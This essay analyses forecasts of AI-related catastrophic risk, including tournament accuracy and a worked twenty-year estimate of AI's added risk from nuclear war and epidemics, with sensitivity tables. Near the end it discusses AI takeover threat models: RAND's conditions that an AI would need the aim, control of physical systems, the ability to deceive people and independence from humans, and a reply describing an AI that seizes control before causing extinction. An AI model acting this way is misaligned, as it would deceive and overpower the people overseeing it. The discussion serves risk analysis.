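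The threshold explains only part of the difference. The Wave 9 experts gave at most a one-in-four chance by 2031 to an event that needed only 50 deaths or the same $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave nearly as high a chance to just one of 24 categories, with a far higher death threshold. Harms such as the loss of democratic norms may account for some of this. Saeri and colleagues also report averages, which tend to be higher than medians like the panel's. Their experts rated only the risks they knew well, which Saeri and colleagues acknowledge may be the ones that worry them most.

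The 24 risks overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some catastrophes twice. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they expect the risks to be correlated. For the four risks in the table, that chance would be 21.5% if the smaller risks happened only alongside the largest, 58% if all four were independent, and 77% if no two could happen together.

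The study doesn't include a scenario without AI for comparison, so it can't show how much risk AI adds. It can help with deciding whether to adopt sensible measures, which the experts estimated would lower the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 points in five years. The survey described these measures in a single sentence, so different experts may have imagined different ones.

### How far to trust these forecasts

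Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, and all 38 concerned the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by 2025, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

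On each of the four questions, the specialists gave the true outcome between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. This favours the specialists, but by less than it seems to, because all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. The evidence is therefore closer to one ratio of two to four than to the product of all four, about 65, which would be strong evidence if the questions were independent. It also concerns only the speed of AI progress, and someone who predicts that correctly can still be wrong about the danger.

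Superforecasters and specialists both overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their error on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and specialists $3.50. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

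The typical forecaster in each group did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change or extended the current trend. But these rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, and such rules are useless for estimating how unlikely a catastrophe is. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, which is a good reason to report medians.

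Accuracy on the tournament's early questions has so far not shown whose long-range forecasts to believe, although the organisers had hoped it would. The most accurate participants were neither more nor less worried about the year 2100 than the least accurate.

The early results suggest that the superforecasters' 2.13% estimate is out of date by their own reasoning. In a follow-up survey, they put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 1% if AI that can cheaply replace all human labour arrives by 2070. The same people's forecast without that condition was 0.225%. Forecasters who learn that AI is progressing much faster than they expected should therefore move some way from the lower figure towards the higher one.

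Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, left both groups' views almost unchanged. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, especially on questions that nobody can check for decades. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

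The organisers could not check forecasts for dates after 2030 in time to reward accuracy, so they rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The five AI specialists who did this best gave AI a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 12% for AI specialists in general. Five people is a very small sample, and the method may reward familiarity with one's colleagues more than skill at predicting events. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

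The wording of a question can also change the result. An early report from the 2026 panel's organisers said experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the survey had actually asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of the world. Someone who is sure that 23% of the panel will choose it would answer 23%, and so would someone who sees a 23% chance that everyone will, even though the first person sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it. After the criticism, the institute corrected the wording in the report that accompanied *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

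The mistake would also affect any overall forecast. If progress could only be rapid, with a total risk of 15%, or slow, with a total risk of 6.7%, a 23% chance of rapid progress would give an overall risk of 8.6% by 2100, and a 50% chance would give 10.9%.

New evidence may not settle the larger disagreement soon. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people who were very worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups then looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best questions that would resolve by 2030 was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty.

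## A worked estimate and how to check it

An estimate of AI's share of catastrophic risk is easier to check when it is built up route by route, because forecasters can give a single figure without showing how they reached it. The example below covers 2027 through 2046 and counts events that kill at least 10 million people. It compares the risk with that in a world without capable AI. All the inputs are illustrative, including those that come from surveys.

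| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war that kills 10 million, without AI | 0.24% a year | Median nuclear expert, 2024 |
| Human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000, without AI | 0.3% a year | Median biology specialist, 2025 |
| Share of those epidemics that kill 10 million | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| AI's effect on nuclear war | × 1.25 | Inferred from experts' views of one policy |
| AI's effect on epidemics | × 5 | The same biology specialists |

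The specialists' fivefold increase was for epidemics with 100,000 deaths. Using it here assumes that AI makes the deadliest epidemics more likely by the same factor.

### Combining the two routes

If one epidemic in ten reaches 10 million deaths, the baseline for epidemics is 0.3% × 0.1, or 0.03% a year.

| | Without AI | With AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war, per year | 0.24% | 0.30% | 0.06 points |
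| Human-caused epidemic, per year | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.12 points |
| Both, per year | 0.27% | 0.45% | 0.18 points |
| Both, over 20 years | 5.3% | 8.6% | 3.3 points |

The last row comes from the hazard formula. With AI, for example, it is 1 − exp(−0.0045 × 20), or 8.6%.

AI raises the risk of an epidemic by 400% and the risk of nuclear war by 25%. The relative increase is sixteen times larger for epidemics, but the increase in percentage points is only twice as large, because the baseline risk of an epidemic is an eighth that of nuclear war. Even with AI, nuclear war is still more likely than an epidemic.

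Adding the yearly rates assumes that the two dangers are independent. Murray and colleagues make the same assumption when they combine separate paths to a disaster:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × …

When two paths to catastrophe share a step, estimators calculate the probability of that step once instead of combining the two paths' total probabilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a war between great powers within twenty years, and that such a war would have a 25% chance of turning into a nuclear catastrophe and a 10% chance of leading to a deliberate epidemic. The two paths then have probabilities of 5% and 2%, and treating them as independent gives a 6.9% chance of at least one of these outcomes. Counting the war once gives 0.2 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.9), or 6.5%.

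The overlap between epidemics and nuclear war could in principle be larger. If the epidemics in the worked estimate happened only in futures that also had a nuclear war, AI would raise the total by only 1.1 points, from 4.7% to 5.8%. So much overlap is very unlikely, because a small group can start an epidemic in peacetime.

### Catastrophes that need neither weapon

Some AI catastrophes would involve no nuclear or biological weapon. RAND describes a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* and the other surveys behind the estimate don't cover such events, so the estimate needs a separate term for them. Murray and colleagues call a term for unmodelled causes a "leak" and set it to zero for simplicity, though they acknowledge that they haven't included every path.

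There is no good basis for choosing a value for this term. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses how AI might contribute to extinction or permanent disempowerment but, by design, gives no probability. The worked estimate uses 0.05% a year. That raises the total risk with AI to 0.50% a year, or 9.5% over twenty years, and the added risk to 4.2 percentage points. The term is zero in the comparison world, so all of it counts as added risk.

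Filling this gap with a survey figure for all AI-related catastrophes could count some risks twice, because "AI-related" can include nuclear wars that AI helped to start and epidemics that it helped someone cause. The estimate already includes 0.18 points a year for those. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a 5% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 if AI progresses rapidly, which is about 0.21% a year. Adding that to the 0.45% from the two routes would give a twenty-year risk of 12.4%, of which AI adds 7.1 points. The 0.05% amounts to assuming that about a quarter of the survey's rate involves neither weapon.

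The survey figure also covers only events that kill at least a tenth of humanity, so it leaves out AI disasters that kill between 10 million and 800 million people. This omission makes the figure too low for this estimate, while the double counting makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger. The same panel's 62% probability for an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage does not help, because hardly any such events would kill millions.

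The gap between the panel's forecasts for slow and rapid progress is equivalent to about 0.17 points a year. Its closeness to the 0.18 points from the two routes is a coincidence, because the first figure compares two worlds with AI at a threshold of 800 million deaths, while the second compares a world with AI to one without it at a threshold of 10 million.

A list of hazards can lead to the same mistake. RAND (2024) assessed AI alongside nuclear war, severe pandemics, asteroids and other dangers to inform FEMA, the US emergency management agency. Anyone who gave each hazard a probability and added them up would first have to decide whether to count a nuclear war caused by AI under AI or under nuclear war.

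### Changing one input at a time

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. The brackets show the total risk over twenty years without AI and with it. With every input at its central value, AI adds 4.2 points.

| Input | Range | Added risk at the low end | Added risk at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear baseline | 0.05% to 1% a year | 3.5 points (1.6% → 5.1%) | 6.6 points (18.6% → 25.2%) |
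| Epidemic baseline, 100,000 deaths | 0.005% to 1% a year | 2.1 points (4.7% → 6.8%) | 9.0 points (6.6% → 15.6%) |
| Share of epidemics that kill 10 million | 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 | 3.1 points (5.0% → 8.1%) | 7.4 points (6.1% → 13.5%) |
| AI's effect on nuclear war | × 0.8 to × 2 | 2.2 points (5.3% → 7.5%) | 7.4 points (5.3% → 12.7%) |
| AI's effect on epidemics | × 2 to × 7 | 2.6 points (5.3% → 7.9%) | 5.3 points (5.3% → 10.6%) |
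| Separate AI term | 0 to 0.2% a year | 3.3 points (5.3% → 8.6%) | 6.9 points (5.3% → 12.2%) |
| All six together | | −0.2 points (1.0% → 0.8%) | 32.5 points (22.1% → 54.6%) |

Each baseline's range covers roughly the middle half of the estimates from the experts or forecasters surveyed. The range for epidemics comes from Parry and colleagues, whose definition also counted outbreaks that did a trillion dollars of damage. The low value for AI's effect on epidemics reflects another of their results. When they asked forecasters to imagine a trial in which AI made novices five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, the median forecast of a large outbreak only slightly more than doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%. The high value is close to Righetti's result for attacks by individuals.

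AI could plausibly have little effect on the risk of nuclear war or raise it substantially. RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* concludes that the scenarios it examines are unlikely to trigger a major war directly, because deterrence and crisis management still restrain leaders. That supports a multiplier close to 1. But *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a state with truly effective missile defence could strike first without fearing retaliation. If AI made such a defence possible, a multiplier of 2 might be too low.

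Over these ranges, varying the epidemic baseline changes the added risk most, from 2.1 to 9.0 percentage points. Its range is so wide because forecasters' estimates differ by a factor of 200. Varying the nuclear baseline has a much larger effect on the total risk with AI, which goes from 5.1% to 25.2%, but a smaller effect on the part that AI adds. Two people can therefore disagree widely about the total risk and still give similar estimates of AI's contribution.

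If every input instead changes by the same proportion, AI's nuclear multiplier has the largest effect. Raising it by a tenth, from 1.25 to 1.375, adds 0.03 points a year. Raising the epidemic multiplier by a tenth adds 0.015, and no other input adds more than 0.012. The nuclear multiplier applies to the largest baseline, so a small error in it changes the estimate most. Research on whether it is nearer 1.1 or 1.4 would be more useful than equally precise research on whether the epidemic multiplier is nearer 4.9 or 5.2.

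An older set of forecasts suggests that the epidemic inputs may be too low. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, the median biology specialist in the 2022 tournament gave a 10.25% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill more than 1% of humanity by 2100. That is about 0.14% a year for events that kill at least 80 million people. The worked estimate uses nearly the same rate, 0.15% a year with AI, even though its death threshold is only an eighth as high, so it also counts smaller epidemics. However, only about a tenth of superforecasters gave a probability as high as the median specialist's, and another tenth answered roughly zero.

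### Changing everything together

The range in the last row of the table is unrealistically wide, since six inputs are unlikely to be at their extremes at once. It still leaves out some possible results, because when AI makes nuclear war less likely, it removes more risk if the nuclear baseline is high. With a nuclear baseline of 1% a year and the other five inputs at their low values, AI would lower the twenty-year risk by 3.3 points.

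A better method is to weight each value. Suppose each input has a 50% chance of its central value and a 25% chance of each extreme, independently of the others. The weighted average risk across all 729 combinations is 8.0% over twenty years without AI and 14.5% with it, so AI adds about 6.5 percentage points. Under these weights, there is about a 5% chance that AI lowers the total risk.

The average is well above the central 4.2 points because the high values are much further from the central ones than the low values are. For example, the high epidemic baseline of 1% is 0.7 points above the central 0.3%, while the low baseline of 0.005% is about 0.3 points below it.

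The inputs may not be independent here either, since someone who expects many epidemics may also expect many wars and a large effect from AI. Murray and colleagues deal with this by drawing all the factors in each simulation from a single expert, which keeps a pessimist's figures together. If all six inputs were always low, central or high together, with the same weights, AI would add about 10 points on average instead of 6.5.

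### Lower baselines and benefits from AI

| Case | Without AI | With AI | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 5.3% | 9.5% | 4.2 points |
| Lower baselines | 1.2% | 3.2% | 2.0 points |
| AI has no effect for the first ten years | 5.3% | 7.4% | 2.1 points |
| Safeguards against biological misuse | 5.3% | 7.5% | 2.2 points |
| Nuclear policies that halve the risk of war in both worlds | 3.0% | 6.8% | 3.8 points |
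| AI helps defenders and leaders | 5.3% | 4.5% | −0.8 points |
| Natural pandemics included, and AI prevents a fifth of them | 31.2% | 30.0% | −1.2 points |

The lower baselines are 0.05% a year for nuclear war, from superforecasters, and 0.1% for epidemics with 100,000 deaths. The epidemic figure is the median forecast of the 15 people who best predicted the results of the Active Site trial, made after they had learned those results. Ten of them were superforecasters. With these baselines, the total risk with AI is a third of the central estimate, but AI still adds about half as much risk as it does there, because the separate AI term doesn't depend on either baseline. That term now supplies nearly half of the added risk. For someone who accepts the superforecasters' view of the older dangers, the dangers that AI creates by itself deserve a larger share of attention.

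The specialists estimated that protections on AI models and checks on orders of synthetic genetic material would lower the yearly epidemic risk to 0.4%, close to the 0.3% baseline. With these safeguards, AI would multiply the risk by 1.33 instead of 5.

Williams and colleagues asked nuclear experts about six policies, such as a secure network for crisis communication between leaders. The median expert thought that all six together would halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median superforecaster thought they would cut it by 42%. In the worked estimate, halving the nuclear risk lowers the total risk with AI by 2.7 points, more than the biological safeguards do. But it barely changes how much risk AI adds, because it lowers the total without AI by almost as much. A government that wants to prevent deaths should care about the drop in total risk even if it is mainly worried about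 AI. However, the experts gave each of the two most popular policies only a 15% chance of passing.

In the case where AI helps, it makes nuclear war a fifth less likely, perhaps through better warning and crisis analysis. It still makes large human-caused epidemics five times as frequent, but better defences cut the share that kill 10 million from one in ten to one in forty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists suitable defences, including ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, stocks of advanced protective equipment and systems for spotting new pathogens. This case also assumes AI creates no new route to catastrophe. Without better biological defences, and with the separate term at 0.05%, AI would have to cut the risk of nuclear war by about 70% to leave total catastrophic risk unchanged.

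Counting natural pandemics changes the result much more. Since 1900, the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 have each killed at least 10 million people within five years. (HIV has also killed more than 10 million, but over decades.) Two such pandemics in that time is a rate of about 1.6% a year, six times the baseline for nuclear war and human-caused epidemics combined. If AI prevented one in seven of these pandemics, or kept its death toll below 10 million, that would offset all the risk AI adds in the central estimate. If COVID-19 came from a laboratory, the natural rate would be half as high, and AI would have to do this for two in seven.

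The natural pandemic rate is based on only two events, and nobody has shown that AI can prevent even one pandemic in seven. But an estimate that includes AI's help to attackers and excludes natural pandemics leaves out the area where AI's help to defenders might matter most.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Estimating the risk at another threshold requires a new value for every route. The next table uses the central values for 10 million deaths, and most of its other values are guesses.

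| Threshold | Nuclear baseline | Epidemic baseline | Separate AI term | Risk over 20 years | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 deaths | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 14.8% → 35.9% | 21.1 points |
| 10 million deaths | 0.24% | 0.03% | 0.05% | 5.3% → 9.5% | 4.2 points |
| A tenth of humanity | 0.06% | 0.006% | 0.025% | 1.3% → 2.6% | 1.3 points |

The guesses for a tenth of humanity aren't far from the 2022 superforecasters' rates, about 0.05% a year for nuclear weapons and 0.01% for engineered pathogens. (The second comes from their 0.8% chance by 2100, which the EA Forum reports.)

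The yearly added risk falls by a factor of 16 from the first row to the last. Epidemics account for more than four fifths of it at 100,000 deaths but less than two fifths at a tenth of humanity, where the separate AI term contributes just as much. A policymaker who wants to prevent the smaller disasters should concentrate on biological misuse, but that would not address most of the added risk of larger ones.

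Extinction is so much harder to cause than a lesser catastrophe that some routes to catastrophe may be unable to cause it at all. RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. It examined nuclear war, pathogens and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). It considered whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and gave no probability.

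A team led by Michael Vermeer found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. He explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if AI launched all of the more than 12,000 existing warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

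Extinction by disease was harder to dismiss. Even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Many communities would also isolate themselves. The analysis could neither show that pathogens were a likely extinction risk nor rule it out.

The RAND researchers considered geoengineering a true extinction threat, because factories can make gases that warm the planet far more than carbon dioxide does. But The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes them as saying that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental in causing this effect". The existence of a route to extinction therefore doesn't show that AI adds any risk through it.

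For the worked estimate, this means that AI's effect on nuclear war accounts for about a quarter of the yearly added risk at 10 million deaths but almost none at extinction. The formula may also fail at extinction because it adds up separate routes, which misses any extinction that needs two of them. RAND notes that several methods together could succeed where each would fail alone, and that survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next.

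They also concluded that AI would need four things to cause extinction: the aim of doing so, control of key physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human help. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be 1 in 10,000. If a sufficiently advanced AI would have either all four or none, the chance would be 1 in 10.

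*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that an AI could first take control, which requires far fewer deaths than killing everyone directly, and then cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led the Netherlands, a country of nine million, to surrender. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already existed, so the example is weak evidence about AI. One commenter also answered that RAND had deliberately limited its question to ways of killing everyone.

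Any estimate based on deaths does have the gap this objection points to. If AI took permanent control after killing 100,000 people, the event would meet the lowest threshold in the table but not the 10 million threshold, even though it might be worse than most events that kill 10 million or more. An analyst who cares about such outcomes has to define them separately, without using a death toll.

### Errors to look for

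Most errors in an estimate of added risk push it in a predictable direction.

| Error | Effect on the estimated added risk | Size in the worked estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A rate for a low threshold used at a higher one | Too high | 20.7 points instead of 4.2, if every epidemic with 100,000 deaths counted |
| A baseline that already contains AI | Too low if subtracted from a forecast with AI, too high if multiplied by a correct ratio | About 0.1 points |
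| AI's share of the total read as what AI adds | Usually too high | 6.4 points instead of 4.2, for a share of 67% |
| Medians multiplied together and treated as an average | Usually too low | 4.2 points instead of 6.5 |
| Defences left out | Too high | 4.2 points instead of a possible −0.8 or −1.2 |
| No end date | Either | About 2 points over ten years, 16 over a century |
| More precision than the inputs support | None, but it hides the other errors | |

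Different thresholds are easy to miss when sources use similar words. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a summary of the 2026 survey of 272 experts, includes a financial loss of $100 billion among "catastrophic outcomes". Samotsvety set its threshold at a million direct deaths in a single year. Neither figure could go into the worked estimate without conversion.

The study by Williams and colleagues is careful, but it gives two different figures for the same 2015 poll of security experts. Its table implies a 0.45% yearly chance of a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War, which killed about 80 million people, while its text describes the poll as giving 5% over 25 years, or about 0.2% a year. The table's figure is also nearly twice the rate that the study's own experts gave for 10 million deaths, although the larger event can't be more likely. A reviewer should check the poll's original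 question before using either figure.

The baselines in the worked estimate may already include AI's effect. The nuclear multiplier of 1.25 assumes that AI accounted for a fifth of the experts' 0.24%, so the rate without AI was about 0.19%, and multiplying 0.24% by 1.25 counts AI's effect twice. The epidemic baseline may instead lead the estimate to understate AI's effect. If the specialists' 0.3% already allowed for a 10% chance of capable AI, the rate without it was about 0.17%, and AI's true multiplier is nearly 9. Correcting both baselines gives a risk of 4.1% without AI and 8.4% with it, so AI adds 4.3 percentage points instead of 4.2. The two errors nearly cancel here, but they may not in other estimates.

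The share of catastrophic risk that involves AI can overstate how much risk AI adds. Suppose that, in the world with AI, it is one of the causes of half the nuclear wars, nine tenths of the epidemics and all the catastrophes in the separate term. AI is then involved in 67% of the total 9.5% risk, or 6.4 percentage points, but 2.2 of those points would exist without AI. A survey that counted only catastrophes that AI caused directly could instead understate the added risk.

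A reviewer should also check how a group combined its answers into one number. For questions that depended heavily on judgment, Samotsvety used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary average does. If one forecaster says 0.1% and another says 10%, the geometric method gives about 1% and the ordinary average about 5%. Neither method is a mistake, but a fivefold difference in the baseline produces a fivefold difference in the added risk.

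The end date of an estimate matters most when AI changes the timing of a danger. If AI only brings a catastrophe forward, it counts as added risk only if the estimate's period ends before the catastrophe would otherwise have happened.

The unrounded central estimate is 4.26 percentage points, but even its second digit depends on guesses such as the one-in-ten share of epidemics. Plausible changes to a single input move the result anywhere from about 2 to 9 points. These inputs support only an estimate of about 4 points, which is more likely to be too low than too high if AI does little for defence.
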